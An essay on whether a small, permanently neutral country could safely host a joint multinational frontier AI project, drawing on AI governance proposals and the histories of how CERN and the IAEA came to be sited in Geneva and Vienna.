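# A small neutral state as host of a joint frontier AI project

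## What would the host of a joint AI project be keeping, and where have people proposed to put it?

In a joint frontier AI project, several governments would together fund, govern and build the most advanced AI systems, work that a handful of private companies, most of them American or Chinese, do today. No such project exists yet. Its advocates usually cite as a precedent CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, or Intelsat, the consortium through which governments built a global satellite communications network. They disagree about who should join and who should make decisions. Any version of the project would need a physical site, and the government of that territory, the host state, would control the roads, power lines and police around it. The other members would have to trust the host not to use that control for its own benefit.

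One option is to choose a small, permanently neutral country as host, because it could do little with the facility alone. Permanent neutrality is a standing commitment to stay out of wars between other states and out of military alliances. The obvious models are Switzerland, which hosts CERN, and Austria, which hosts the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that inspects nuclear sites. Whether such a country would be a good choice depends first on what it would be holding.

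### What the site would contain

The core of the project would be a data centre, a building full of specialised chips for AI computation. Developers use it to train a neural network by passing enormous amounts of text and other data through the network and adjusting its billions of internal numbers until it performs well. The adjusted numbers, called model weights, are the finished product. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, a long post setting out a "CERN for AI", calls them "just a list of numbers". A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

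Whoever has that file and enough chips can run the model. Running a model is called inference, and how it differs from training matters for siting. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, note that the cost of inference grows with the number of users and can be incurred wherever those users are. Training costs the same however many people later use the model, and it requires massive, concentrated computing power. They project that the cost of the leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the leading chip cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion, though they caution about the method's reliability.

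Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, projects higher requirements. If the trends of the time continued, a frontier training run in 2030 would need tens of millions of H100-class chips (the H100 was Nvidia's leading AI chip when the forecast's baseline was set) and 5 gigawatts of power, about what a city of a million people uses. It would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. On either projection, hosting a training site would mean hosting heavy industry.

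Most of what the host would be keeping is hard to steal unnoticed. A power station or a cooling plant can't be moved across a border in secret. Chips can be moved, but a useful number of them would fill trucks. They also age, so to stay at the frontier a project has to keep buying the next generation from a supply chain in which, by Belfield's count, many steps have only one to three companies.

The staff are a harder case because they know the training methods. Abecassis and colleagues note that frontier developers protect those methods mainly as trade secrets, since a patent would reveal them. Belfield recalls Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist who passed secrets of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American atomic bomb programme, to the Soviet Union without needing to take any uranium. Brundage would divide the project's technical secrets among teams so that a single leaker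 could reveal only some of them, but concedes that too much division might make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project.

### Seizure and the covert copy

Seizure would mean that the host state openly breaks the agreement by taking control of the facility or its contents. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a Forethought note by the philosopher William MacAskill, discusses the fear that the United States would take full control of the project's data centres once the project has built artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the note, AGI means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can.

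A host that seized the project would get the chips, the weights and any staff who agreed to stay. The other members would know at once and could respond. Belfield proposes that the countries that dominate the chip supply withhold advanced chips from any state that sets itself up as an unregulated "compute haven". The same countries could cut off a host that had seized a joint facility. The host's existing machines would keep running, but they would fall behind as newer chips went elsewhere. How well this threat protects the other members depends on how much the host could do with the existing model before the shortage began to hurt, which may be a great deal if the model is at the level of AGI.

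A covert copy of the weights, by contrast, leaves the original in place and the project running. No chips change hands, no member quits in protest, and the host still receives whatever prestige and income the project brings.

Belfield touches on this problem when discussing how members would use a finished model. One option is to send the weights to licensed companies or public agencies in each member country, which could then adapt the model and run it locally. Belfield compares this to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships it to power stations under IAEA supervision, and adds that inspectors would have to watch the licensees for copying. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because an inspector can discover missing uranium by measuring the stock, while copying a file leaves the original in place. Members would have to detect the copying itself through access records or an informer,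 or infer it later from the behaviour of somebody else's model.

Before a joint project pools any advanced capabilities, Brundage wants outsiders to be able to trust that weights cannot leave the data centre without "a highly visible series of decisions with many people involved". Brundage puts this step first because, without it, whatever the project develops would probably be stolen.

Belfield's licensing option also means that the training site might not hold the only full copy of the weights. If every member received a copy, the choice of host would still determine who could seize the large computers, but it would have much less effect on who could leak the weights.

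A great power that protects the host, pays it or can put pressure on it might also use a copy of the weights. Only the United States and China now have enough computing power to be obvious recipients. Abecassis and colleagues put the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75% in 2025, the Chinese share at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. MacAskill already lists a threat to sell weights to China among the ways other democracies might one day gain leverage over the United States.

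### Neutral ground

The fullest case for a neutral host predates the current generation of AI. Fischer and Wenger (2019), of the Center for Security Studies at ETH Zurich, proposed a "politically neutral, international, and interdisciplinary hub for basic AI research". They feared that a race between great powers, and between the companies those powers increasingly treat as strategic resources, would push immature technology into use. Their hub would recruit leading researchers, study the risks of AI, advise on norms and train students. Any state could join, though they expected a "coalition of the willing" to start it. They also suggested linking the hub to the United Nations, as the IAEA is.

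Proponents argued that Switzerland would be a credible host because it is neutral and stable, houses a large part of the UN, is outside the European Union, and has strong technical universities. They gave particular weight to its past efforts to ensure that CERN did only civilian research.

These are reasons why other states would be willing to come. They have little to do with what would stop the host from taking the project's results for itself, but in this design it would have little reason to. The hub would make its results available to all member states as a collective good, so a Swiss official who copied them would gain almost nothing that Switzerland was not already due. Fischer and Wenger wanted the host to benefit. They expected the hub to integrate Swiss research, industry and government more closely and to draw researchers who would otherwise go to Silicon Valley. Swissinfo, the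 international service of the Swiss public broadcaster, has reported a similar pitch from Kaufmann, the founder of the laboratory Lab42, who sees Davos, where the lab is based, as politically neutral ground for AI development.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to train advanced AI. Its members would ban training runs above a set size everywhere else. The consortium would keep its systems off the internet, compartmentalize its scientists' work and bind them to secrecy under threat of prison. If the ban held, the model weights kept there would have no equal elsewhere, which would make the host's position extremely sensitive.

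Hausenloy and colleagues propose a facility in a "geopolitically and geographically neutral and secure location", but do not choose a site. A footnote offers Singapore as an example, for its technological expertise, technocratic government, stability and strong relationship with both the United States and China. That relationship is partly commercial, as Ang (2026) reported in *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore*. It is a good reason to expect both powers to accept Singapore as a host, but either power might also use it to ask Singapore for favours, a difficulty that Hausenloy and colleagues do not discuss alongside the example. They also allow for a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories in place of one, with somewhat less security and control. Several hosts would then need to meet the neutrality requirement.

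### Where the power already lies

Belfield objects that CERN is the wrong model. Particle physics has few military uses, while frontier AI has many, so rivals who can share an accelerator could not share a frontier AI project. Belfield considers a joint project between the United States and China neither feasible nor desirable, and instead proposes a partnership of the American government, its allies and the leading Western companies. The F-35 fighter programme is the closer precedent for this. Allies would share the cost and supply chips, talent and energy, and the American government would probably make the final decisions.

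Because of the project's membership, the clusters would stand inside the United States, and the American national security community would run their physical, cyber and personnel security. Belfield considers spreading a cluster over several countries but finds that this would be slower and more expensive, citing an experiment in which a small model trained 1.7 to 2.3 times slower when its developers distributed the work. A distributed cluster would also be harder to secure and monitor, and the partners would find it harder to convince outsiders that no secret training run was under way. The choice among American locations would depend on factors such as electricity, land, geological stability and domestic politics. A nearby international city would also help, as Geneva helps CERN.

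This is a reasonable way to prevent theft by outsiders, but it gives the allies very little protection against the host. They could complain or withdraw, as Belfield says, but by then the weights would be in a building that American agencies guard. The rationale for accepting this is that the plan is being compared with a project that the United States runs alone, and even a consultative role would be better for the allies than that.

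MacAskill proposes a more divided arrangement, founded by the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with four countries important to chipmaking: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. None of the founding members is permanently neutral. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and the rest in the other founding countries. MacAskill favours this split partly to make the project attractive to the US government, without which he thinks it could not happen, and partly because electricity is generally cheaper in the United States than in the other likely founding countries, and its supply is easier to expand.

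The United States would also hold 52% of the votes, enough to carry most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The Forethought note therefore gives the largest share of machines to the state it identifies as most likely to defect, and proposes to restrain that state by using kill switches and dividing the weights among the founders. MacAskill presents the proposal as unfinished and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

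Splitting the sites among several hosts limits what any one of them can seize, since each holds only some of the machines. But if each site needs a complete working copy of the weights, more governments are in a position to copy them secretly. Divided weights are therefore important to MacAskill's version, though he includes them only if they prove technically feasible.

Brundage's post belongs on this side of the argument, with a qualification. Brundage calls for the United States to lead from the beginning, with early roles for its closest intelligence partners and the chip-making countries, and hopes that China and eventually every country will take part. The post names no host. Brundage wants to separate the physical location of AI capabilities from the distribution of power over them, citing CERN and electricity utilities, which concentrate equipment but spread influence over its use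 widely. If rules and voting rights were enough to distribute that power, the host could be chosen for cheap electricity and good security. But the separation holds only as long as the host respects it, which a host seizing the project would not do.

### Plans without an address

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a European institution for trustworthy general-purpose AI. It would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. Its initial members would be the states of the EU and the wider European Economic Area, along with trusted partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. The executive summary describes the governing boards and a legal form under EU law but does not name a site, in Geneva or elsewhere. A later proposal from the Centre, *The RAISE trilemma*, combines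 a central hub with a network of programmes across the continent.

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that she wanted to "replicate the success of CERN in Geneva". When Swiss journalists asked what this meant for Switzerland, a Commission spokeswoman replied that the initiative was normally for EU countries and that the reference to CERN was symbolic and implied no Swiss role, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’*. The Commission had in mind a network of hubs with no single headquarters. The Swiss communications ministry said there were no concrete discussions about taking part or hosting, though it was open to such collaborations in general.

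Max Reddel, who co-wrote the blueprint, told Swissinfo that nobody had yet defined the locations and that Switzerland was still in the running. Andrea Rizzoli, who directs an AI institute in Lugano, was more pessimistic, noting that the EU already excludes non-members from projects in fields it considers strategic, such as cyber security, and might do the same with AI. Fischer and Wenger saw Switzerland's position outside the EU as an advantage because it would help attract members from other regions, but it is a reason to leave Switzerland out of a project meant to strengthen Europe.

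Swiss public efforts have gone mostly into meetings and shared research access. The national government, the Federal Council, plans to host a global AI summit in 2027. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) identifies trusted convening and practical governance "rather than scale" as the country's comparative advantage. Switzerland also backs ICAIN, which ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes as shared computing infrastructure for many users. None of these efforts involves keeping the only copy of a frontier model.

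Abecassis and colleagues, a group of 29 that includes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, leave the choice of site to the founding members of the partnership they propose. They recommend a few core facilities, fewer than the number of participating states, because researchers need a critical mass of colleagues and concentrated computing still performs somewhat better than dispersed computing. They also want the partnership to use as little computing power as possible in non-member countries, where a foreign provider could tamper with a model or cut off access. This would rule out as host any state that stayed out of the partnership to preserve its neutrality.

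Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, favours developing AGI through one or more companies with shareholders all over the world. Bostrom calls the model "geographically neutral", meaning only that any technologically capable country could host it; the worked example is American. The company would spread a significant part of its data centres over several countries, as far as security allowed, to make it harder for any government to expropriate them. If the United States went back on its commitments, other governments might, as a last resort, seize the assets on their own soil. In Bostrom's design, the power to seize is thus a safeguard for members against the main host, but it works only if they can use what they seize, so a state too small to use a data centre would be poorly placed to enforce the commitments.

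### Has anyone argued for a host too small to exploit the project?

Nobody who proposes a specific location makes this argument explicitly. Fischer and Wenger come closest when their closing sentence calls Switzerland a "highly developed small state", but they are praising its technological capabilities. Hausenloy and colleagues give four reasons for choosing Singapore. Size is not one of them, and the first, technological expertise, if anything counts against the argument. Belfield and MacAskill both choose the country best able to exploit the project alone, because they doubt that a project without that country would succeed or even begin.

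The fear behind the argument is still familiar. MacAskill plans for a host that defects and Bostrom for expropriation by a government, and both respond by dividing up machines, shares, votes, or the weights themselves. None of these proposals develops a defence of the different remedy of choosing a host because it is weak. Any precedents for that remedy lie in the older practice of placing international bodies in Switzerland and Austria.

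## Why were CERN and the IAEA placed in Switzerland and Austria?

Governments chose Geneva for CERN in October 1952 and had settled on Vienna for the IAEA by the summer of 1956. Both decisions had other candidate cities, and archives and official histories preserve much of the debate. If anyone at the time wanted a host too weak to exploit the organization on its own, that idea should appear in these records.

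### Four candidates for one laboratory

European countries founded CERN to buy a machine that none of them would pay for alone. In *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN*, Kowarski (1961), one of the physicists who planned the laboratory, describes scientists who needed large equipment and politicians who wanted visible joint projects. Nuclear physics attracted public money, but since Hiroshima it had also been subject to secrecy. The founders therefore chose a neighbouring field, high-energy physics, in which a machine called an accelerator fires particles at a target so that physicists can study what comes out. Strasser (2009) points out in *The Coproduction of Neutral Science and Neutral State in Cold War Europe* that an accelerator was also a less military choice than a reactor, because reactors produce plutonium.

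A provisional council of European governments first met in May 1952 and set an end-of-July deadline for bids to host the laboratory, according to CERN's *Early beginnings*. Switzerland offered Geneva, Denmark offered Copenhagen, France offered Longjumeau, near Paris, and the Netherlands offered the war-damaged area around Arnhem. Switzerland was the only one of the four bidders outside NATO. Kowarski's planning group sent the local authorities in each place the same questionnaire and compared the answers.

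The council met in Amsterdam in early October to choose a site. Nikhef's *CERN* (2024), an anniversary article from the Dutch institute for subatomic physics, retells the meeting from CERN's official history. After a day of presentations, everyone agreed that all four sites met the technical requirements, so the choice became political. Denmark withdrew first. Other delegates found Copenhagen cold, out of the way and too much under the influence of Niels Bohr, the senior figure in European physics. The British, who had at first been Bohr's allies, also decided that the city was too close to Russia. The Danes withdrew on condition that Copenhagen become a centre for theory, and the council kept CERN's theoretical work there for what it expected to be the first three years.

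France dropped out next, mainly because many countries preferred a "smaller and less dominant" host. That left Geneva and Arnhem. Italy and France openly supported Geneva, while Britain, Germany and the northern countries wanted Arnhem, partly because they had long had good relations with Dutch physicists. Jan Hendrik Bannier, who represented the Netherlands, recalled thirty years later that the French would have walked away if the fight had gone on long, and that insisting on Arnhem might have endangered the whole project. The Netherlands withdrew, and the council chose Geneva unanimously. *European Physics Laboratory* (Physics Today, 1952) gives the date of the decision as 6 October.

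SCNAT's *CERN and Switzerland* (2024), an article from the Swiss Academy of Sciences, quotes the official history's reasons for choosing Geneva: the city was central, beautiful and "in a small, politically neutral country, with an established tradition of hosting international organisations". CERN's *Where to build?* gives much the same reasons, but cites Swiss neutrality during the war rather than neutrality in general. Genève internationale's *CERN*, a chapter in a history of the city's international buildings, adds that France was not unhappy to see the laboratory go to a French-speaking city.

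The word "small" does appear in the record, right next to "neutral", but the delegates seem to have meant that the host should not dominate the laboratory. France was the only large country among the bidders, and together with Germany and Britain it would pay almost three-quarters of the costs. A site outside Paris would also have put the laboratory on French territory. Copenhagen met a similar objection even though Denmark is small, because Bohr's institute would have overshadowed anything next to it. Kowarski recalls proposals to build CERN around an existing national centre, particularly the one in Copenhagen. They lost to the view that the laboratory had to be autonomous to show that it belonged to several nations.

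Smallness also can't explain why Geneva beat Arnhem in the final round, since the Netherlands wasn't a dominant power either. Neutrality is a possible explanation, although the countries that backed Arnhem were willing to put the laboratory in a NATO state. According to Bannier, Geneva won because France cared more about the outcome than Arnhem's supporters did.

### Switzerland's conditions

Long before Amsterdam, the Swiss government had decided what kind of laboratory it would accept. In November 1951 it instructed its delegates to a conference of UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, to propose Geneva as the site. Strasser, who worked from the Swiss archives, quotes the offer's one nonnegotiable condition, which was that the organisation be open to all European nations, including those of Eastern Europe, keep none of its activities secret, and have purely scientific and civilian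 aims.

This followed from how Switzerland practised neutrality. Max Petitpierre, the foreign minister, divided international bodies into political ones, which Switzerland stayed out of, and "technical" ones, which it joined. Under this policy it belonged to the World Health Organization but not to the UN itself. An atomic laboratory with only Western members could easily look political. A Swiss memo of 1950 had warned that Eastern countries might take atomic cooperation with the West for military cooperation, and would dismiss any talk of purely economic uses as camouflage.

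Albert Picot, a Geneva politician in the delegation, wanted the negotiations to stay under UNESCO, where Eastern countries could still join. He called UNESCO a "glass house" that nobody could suspect of hiding military secrets, and later told the Swiss parliament that people build atomic bombs in extremely secret places, which CERN would not be. Openness was thus a way to prove to outsiders that the laboratory was harmless, and Swiss neutrality helped do the same. Pierre Auger, the French physicist who led the project at UNESCO, was anxious for Switzerland to join. Strasser thinks this was probably because Swiss membership would be the best public guarantee that no large country's military was directing the work.

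Other governments cared less about admitting Eastern members. French and Italian delegates told the Swiss privately that they wanted the laboratory to be exclusively Western, partly because they did not want to give the East valuable information and get nothing back. Britain proposed to exclude Eastern Europe and admit the Commonwealth and the United States. It got the word "European" removed from the description of possible members, and only Switzerland voted against the change. Petitpierre feared that CERN would turn into "a new organization of the Western bloc" and was prepared to give up hosting it if that happened.

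The eventual compromise allowed any country to apply and any existing member to veto the application. The historian John Krige, whom Strasser quotes, said that this "preserved the appearance of openness while masking the reality of exclusivity". The rule made little difference in practice. UNESCO had invited all its European members to the 1951 conference, but Kowarski records that the Eastern European countries did not respond. Yugoslavia, which was communist but nonaligned, did join.

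The CERN convention met all of Switzerland's demands on secrecy. Under Article II, which Kowarski reprints, CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or make them generally available. SCNAT traces both rules to Swiss demands. Many physicists wanted them too, because they feared that military sponsors would set the programme and stop them from sharing results, as they believed had happened in the American national laboratories. The convention also let member states withhold any information whose release they thought would harm their security.

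Switzerland was willing to host CERN because the laboratory would contain no secrets, and the government had been ready to turn it down on less sensitive grounds. This counts against using CERN as a model for a secret AI project. The MAGIC consortium would depend on secrecy, so a government that still followed the 1951 instructions would have to refuse to host it. A modern Swiss government might well decide differently, but it could not cite CERN as a precedent.

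A lack of military interest in nuclear physics was not the reason CERN's other members chose Switzerland. Strasser notes that several European countries, including Switzerland, were running programmes to develop atomic bombs at the time, and that they often kept the line between civilian and military research deliberately vague. The Swiss government had no objection to doing military research alone, and objected only when it involved other countries, since that would breach neutrality. If the delegates had wanted a host with no possible military use for the laboratory's work, this should have counted against Geneva, but no account of the Amsterdam debate mentions it.

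### Rappard's objection and the Geneva vote

The decision still faced local opposition. The Geneva section of the Swiss communist party collected 7,634 signatures for an initiative to ban any nuclear physics institute from the canton. Some supporters feared radiation, and others thought CERN would compromise Swiss neutrality. Léon Nicole told the cantonal parliament that CERN would draw Switzerland deeper into the bloc fighting communism. Also in the parliament, Jean Vincent said that the project's backers were using Swiss neutrality to protect military research for the United States. The communists warned too that Geneva would become a target in the next war. Conservative newspapers also raised concerns about neutrality.

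William Rappard's opposition was more awkward because nobody could call him hostile to international bodies. He had brought the League of Nations to Geneva in 1920 and led the Swiss delegation to the International Labour Conference. He considered CERN a risk not worth taking, and Genève internationale quotes him asking whether Hitler's Germany would have respected Swiss territory "if it had been hosting an institute like this one", with Switzerland and the Third Reich as partners in it.

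Rappard's argument seems to be that a strategic laboratory gives a powerful neighbour a reason to invade, either to secure its own share of the work or to keep the work from an enemy. He assumed the host would be weak and worried about what a stronger member might do to it, rather than what Switzerland might do with the institute. This objection becomes stronger as the contents of the site become more valuable. CERN's supporters had a good reply, that nobody would invade Geneva for results they could read in a journal, but the host of an AI project could not say the same about unpublished model weights.

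Academics and canton officials toured communal halls to argue for the laboratory. On 28 June 1953, voters rejected the ban by 16,539 votes to 7,332, a 69% majority. (Genève internationale gives the larger number as 16,528, and Kowarski slightly overstates the majority as more than 70%.) The member states signed the convention in Paris three days later.

### How Vienna won the IAEA

The IAEA began with a proposal that President Eisenhower made to the UN in December 1953. The countries most advanced in nuclear technology would give uranium and fissile material, the kind that can sustain a chain reaction, to an international agency, which would store it and distribute it for peaceful uses. Bertrand Goldschmidt, who led the French delegation at the conference on the agency's statute, writes in the IAEA's volume of recollections, *International Atomic Energy Agency*, that the agency would work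 as a "bank" whose stock had to be absolutely secure against attack or theft. Governments were still considering such a store when they began to discuss where the agency should go, so for a while the choice of headquarters depended partly on where the material could be kept safely.

American nuclear officials wanted the IAEA to be based in the United States. Commissioner Willard Libby argued for New York City in the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Agenda Planning Session*, a memorandum of 30 March 1956. According to the commission's minutes, the commissioners soon agreed with a recommendation to put the headquarters in the United States, with Geneva as second choice, and had a letter stating this position sent to the State Department.

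By late May 1956, New York was no longer a serious option for the IAEA's headquarters. The best evidence is a declassified U.S. State Department memorandum of 24 May, *Austrian Interest in Selection of Vienna as Permanent Site for IAEA*. C. Burke Elbrick, who worked on European affairs, wrote it to prepare a senior colleague, Robert Murphy, for a meeting the next day with the Austrian ambassador, Karl Gruber. Austria had been asking UN members for support since March. It wanted a major international agency to mark its new UN membership and its independence, which it had regained only in 1955, when the four occupying powers agreed to leave.

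The campaign had worked. Elbrick reported that Vienna was far in the lead, with support from the Soviet bloc, from African and Asian countries, especially India, and from many Western European governments. The Latin Americans were waiting to see what the United States would do. Geneva was the only other city that anyone mentioned favourably, and the Soviet Union seemed willing to accept it too. Elbrick thought that Geneva had some advantages, such as its technical facilities, but that opposing Vienna would be extremely difficult and would probably fail.

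Most of the memorandum lists the arguments Elbrick expected Gruber to make, mostly about the Cold War. Austria was militarily neutral but had shown its Western sympathies in elections and by joining the Council of Europe the month before, despite accusations that joining was unneutral. The United States had invested over a billion dollars in Austria since the war and should show that it still regarded the country as part of the Western world. Hosting the agency might even help preserve Austria's independence. American support for Vienna would also build goodwill, speed up an agreement, and let Washington save its firm disagreements with the Soviets and Indians for harder questions. If Washington opposed Vienna, the Soviets would tell the Austrians that the West had abandoned them.

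The State Department's European staff thought Gruber could also argue that Austria was in the UN and Switzerland was not, that Vienna was cheap and accessible and had a long scientific tradition, and that the Austrian government was willing to provide whatever facilities the agency wanted. Elbrick recommended that Murphy acknowledge that many of these points were valid and raise the matter with the Secretary of State. The memorandum is therefore good evidence of what persuaded the staff, though the list is their forecast of how Gruber would lobby.

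Neutrality appears in this list mainly as something Gruber would need to play down. Knoll and Röhrlich (2024) explain why in *Neutral Austria as the Site of International Organizations*. In 1955 the Eisenhower administration had rejected a Soviet suggestion to hold a summit in Vienna because it did not want to make Austrian neutrality look attractive to other countries. The British worried that Austria would drift from military neutrality into political non-alignment. The State Department came to support Vienna because it saw Austria as neutral in military matters but Western in outlook, and thought it risky to withhold support that Moscow was ready to give.

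Austria's neutrality was a main reason the Soviet Union suggested Vienna for the IAEA, while the United States supported the city in the hope of keeping Austria's sympathies Western. This suggests that rivals can accept the same site even when their reasons are partly opposed. However, a power that supports a host in the hope of influencing it has little reason to stop trying once the institution opens.

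Knoll and Röhrlich also report that American officials feared a pool of fissile material in Austria could give the Soviet Union a pretext to invade. This was close to Rappard's objection, but now a great power was raising it. The Austrian government, which wanted the offices and was happy for the material to go elsewhere, quickly answered that the agency did not have to store it at its headquarters.

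The choice of Vienna was firm by the summer of 1956. Austria took in refugees from the Hungarian uprising that autumn and feared that Moscow would withdraw its support in response, but Moscow did not. The agency and the Austrian government signed their headquarters agreement, the treaty that sets out the agency's immunities, in December 1957. *The Creation of the IAEA*, from the University of Vienna's project on the agency's history, still calls the choice of city under-examined, so further archival research may complicate this account.

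### How much did neutrality matter?

The historians Knoll and Röhrlich conclude from the archives that neutrality was one of several reasons the UN has a seat in Austria, and that Austrians looking back give it far more weight than other governments did at the time. Surveys show that many Austrians believe neutrality was the reason, and a guide on the official tour of the UN complex in Vienna told the two historians the same. They treat this explanation as a political narrative.

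Neutrality can't explain why OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, moved from Geneva to Vienna in 1965, because Switzerland and Austria were both neutral. Switzerland had refused to give OPEC the same privileges as other international organisations, and Austria made a much better offer.

A year later Austria won the headquarters of UNIDO, the UN's industrial development organisation. Its application mentioned neutrality and the country's high level of industrialisation, but Austrian diplomats lobbying for votes emphasised shared political interests and strategic partnerships instead. The government also offered tax breaks and later paid for the whole building. According to UN records, Paris, the capital of a nuclear-armed NATO member, led the first ballot with 30 votes, followed by Nairobi with 26, Vienna with 24 and New York with 12, with Geneva further down. The vote shows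 that UN members did not habitually prefer neutral hosts, though neutrality might still matter for a more sensitive body, since UNIDO had no military secrets.

Austria's neutrality was still useful to the IAEA. Knoll and Röhrlich accept that choosing Vienna avoided a contest between Eastern and Western cities and made travel easier for people from both blocs. These advantages would also matter for an AI project that included both the United States and China, but they would not protect it against theft.

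Austrian politicians also claimed that international organisations protected Austria in turn. Bruno Kreisky, the chancellor, said at the opening of the UN complex in 1979 that a large army would cost more than a UN headquarters and do less for the country's security. Knoll and Röhrlich find that this argument was aimed mostly at voters, and that the governing party used it in 1982 to defend an expensive conference centre. People at the time also knew that international bodies could attract terrorists and spies. In December 1975, terrorists took hostages at OPEC's headquarters in Vienna, and three people died. A small state that agrees to host an AI project because it expects protection might therefore end up with a more attractive target on its territory.

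### What could the hosts have taken?

Nobody in these accounts argues for Switzerland or Austria because it could not exploit the body it hosted. The closest argument is the preference expressed in Amsterdam for a "smaller and less dominant" country, which was mainly about influence over a shared laboratory. Austria would have suited the argument well. The University of Vienna's *Austria and the IAEA* notes that the country has never had nuclear weapons or proposed a programme to build them. The case that Elbrick expected Austria's ambassador to make does not include this point.

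Switzerland also had little to gain from exploiting its position as CERN's host. CERN's convention provided for two accelerators and the buildings to house them. The planners first estimated the cost at 120 million Swiss francs over seven years, and Switzerland promised 4.5 million francs towards equipment and buildings. If Switzerland had seized the site, it would have had machines of little military value and would probably have lost most of the money and many of the people needed to run them. It also had no reason to copy anything secretly, because everyone could read the results and the member states had free access to the drawings and estimates even at the planning stage.

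The IAEA spent its first two decades in the Grand Hotel on Vienna's Ringstrasse, then moved to the UN complex, where Austria charged a rent of one schilling a year. Its files were probably the most useful thing in either building, especially once inspectors began to report on other countries' nuclear sites. Austria could have copied those files in secret, as a host could copy model weights. But an official who copied an inspection report would only have learned something about a reactor abroad, while one who copied the weights would have a working model.

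An earlier plan, proposed by the United States in 1946, would have been a much better precedent. It called for an international authority that would own and run every nuclear operation that could contribute to a weapon. Goldschmidt recalls that the Western experts who worked out the details in 1947 also gave the authority the sole right to make nuclear explosives. Any state that hosted its plants would have faced a temptation similar to the one a joint AI project would create. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, the UN commission gave up in 1948, and no state ever had to hold weapons material for the others. The closest surviving parallels are institutions that store something valuable for many countries, such as the uranium fuel bank that the IAEA later opened in Kazakhstan and the Bank for International Settlements in Basel.

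## Why might a host too small to use a facility be a safer custodian?

If several governments built a uranium enrichment plant together, they might have good reasons to put it in a small country. The American plan of 1946 would have put this kind of facility under international ownership. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that most readily sustains a chain reaction. An enrichment plant raises that share to a few percent for reactor fuel, or to about 90% for weapons.

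The members have to plan for a future host government that would break the agreement if it stood to gain more than it lost. Many governments would keep the agreement even then, but nobody knows who will be in office in twenty years, so the host's potential gains and losses from cheating matter more than its promises.

A small host would gain little from using the plant. Using it requires uranium, spare parts, engineers and someone who needs the product. A large industrial state already has most of these, but a small one could barely run the plant. Selling the plant would be just as hard, because it can't be moved across a border. A foreign government could buy the output or send its own engineers, but the other members would see it doing so.

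If the host seized the facility, the project's other members would know at once because their own staff work there. They could hurt a small country badly, since small economies tend to depend heavily on foreign trade. A country that earns part of its income as a trusted host would also risk losing the other organisations on its territory.

### The seizure inequality

Together, these premises give a simple rule. The host seizes the plant when

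U + P > qL

U is what the host would gain from its own use of the plant, and P is what others would pay. q is the chance that the members catch the host, and L is what it would then lose. In this version, the host keeps U and P even if it is caught, which is reasonable for a plant on its own soil. If the members could disable the plant from abroad, seizing it would be worth less.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a small host that seized the plant could get 2 units of value from running it and 1 from selling its output, but would lose 30 in trade and standing if detected. If detection is certain (q = 1), the host would gain 3 and lose 30, so it leaves the plant alone. Seizure would be worthwhile only if the chance of detection fell below 3 in 30, or 10%, and it is hard to see how anyone could take over a working plant with so little chance of discovery.

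Now suppose an industrial state could get 40 units from the same plant, with everything else unchanged. It would gain 41 and lose 30, so it would seize the plant even though everyone would know.

Being small isn't enough, however. If the small host had few trading partners and no reputation to protect, L might be only 2, and it would seize the plant for a gain of 3. The argument only holds if the host is unable to use the facility and depends heavily on being trusted.

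A small economy limits both what the host could do with a plant and, in absolute terms, what it has to lose. It doesn't limit P, which depends on the buyer's wealth, so a small country can accept as large a payment as any other. In the example, any offer above 28 would make seizure worthwhile. Such an offer is unlikely for an enrichment plant because the buyer couldn't take the plant home.

The inequality also assumes that the host is a single decision-maker. A minister or a general might gain most of P while the whole country bore L, so a choice that was terrible for the state could still attract the person making it. L would also do little to deter a government that expects an invasion or a coup to remove it anyway.

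### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium, the basic ingredient of reactor fuel, at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen, in eastern Kazakhstan. It is a last resort for member states that cannot buy uranium elsewhere. According to The Astana Times' *Modern Challenges Highlight Importance of IAEA LEU Bank in Kazakhstan*, the reserve is meant to encourage nuclear power while discouraging the spread of technologies that could also make weapons. A country that can count on buying fuel has less reason to build its own enrichment plant.

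The IAEA's board authorised the bank in December 2010, and Kazakhstan offered to host it in July 2011, after the agency had asked governments to express interest. The official reasons for accepting were mostly about competence. When the two sides signed the host agreement in August 2015, the IAEA noted that Kazakhstan was the world's largest uranium producer and had nuclear expertise. Kazakhstan also had a good record of giving up dangerous material. It had surrendered the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and in 1994 it helped transfer roughly 600 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium to the United States.

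Kazakhstan's uranium bank is relevant because the country could do so little with the uranium. It is not a precedent for a small or permanently neutral host, since Kazakhstan is huge and belonged to a Russian-led military alliance when the bank opened in 2019.

The bank holds 90 tonnes, enough to fuel one 1,000-megawatt light-water reactor, according to Arms Control Today. Kazakhstan has no enrichment plant, so it could not turn this into weapons material by itself. It also has no working nuclear power station to burn the fuel in. *IAEA Helps Kazakhstan Prepare for Nuclear Infrastructure Review* (Pokidaev, 2026) reports that the country is still preparing to build its first.

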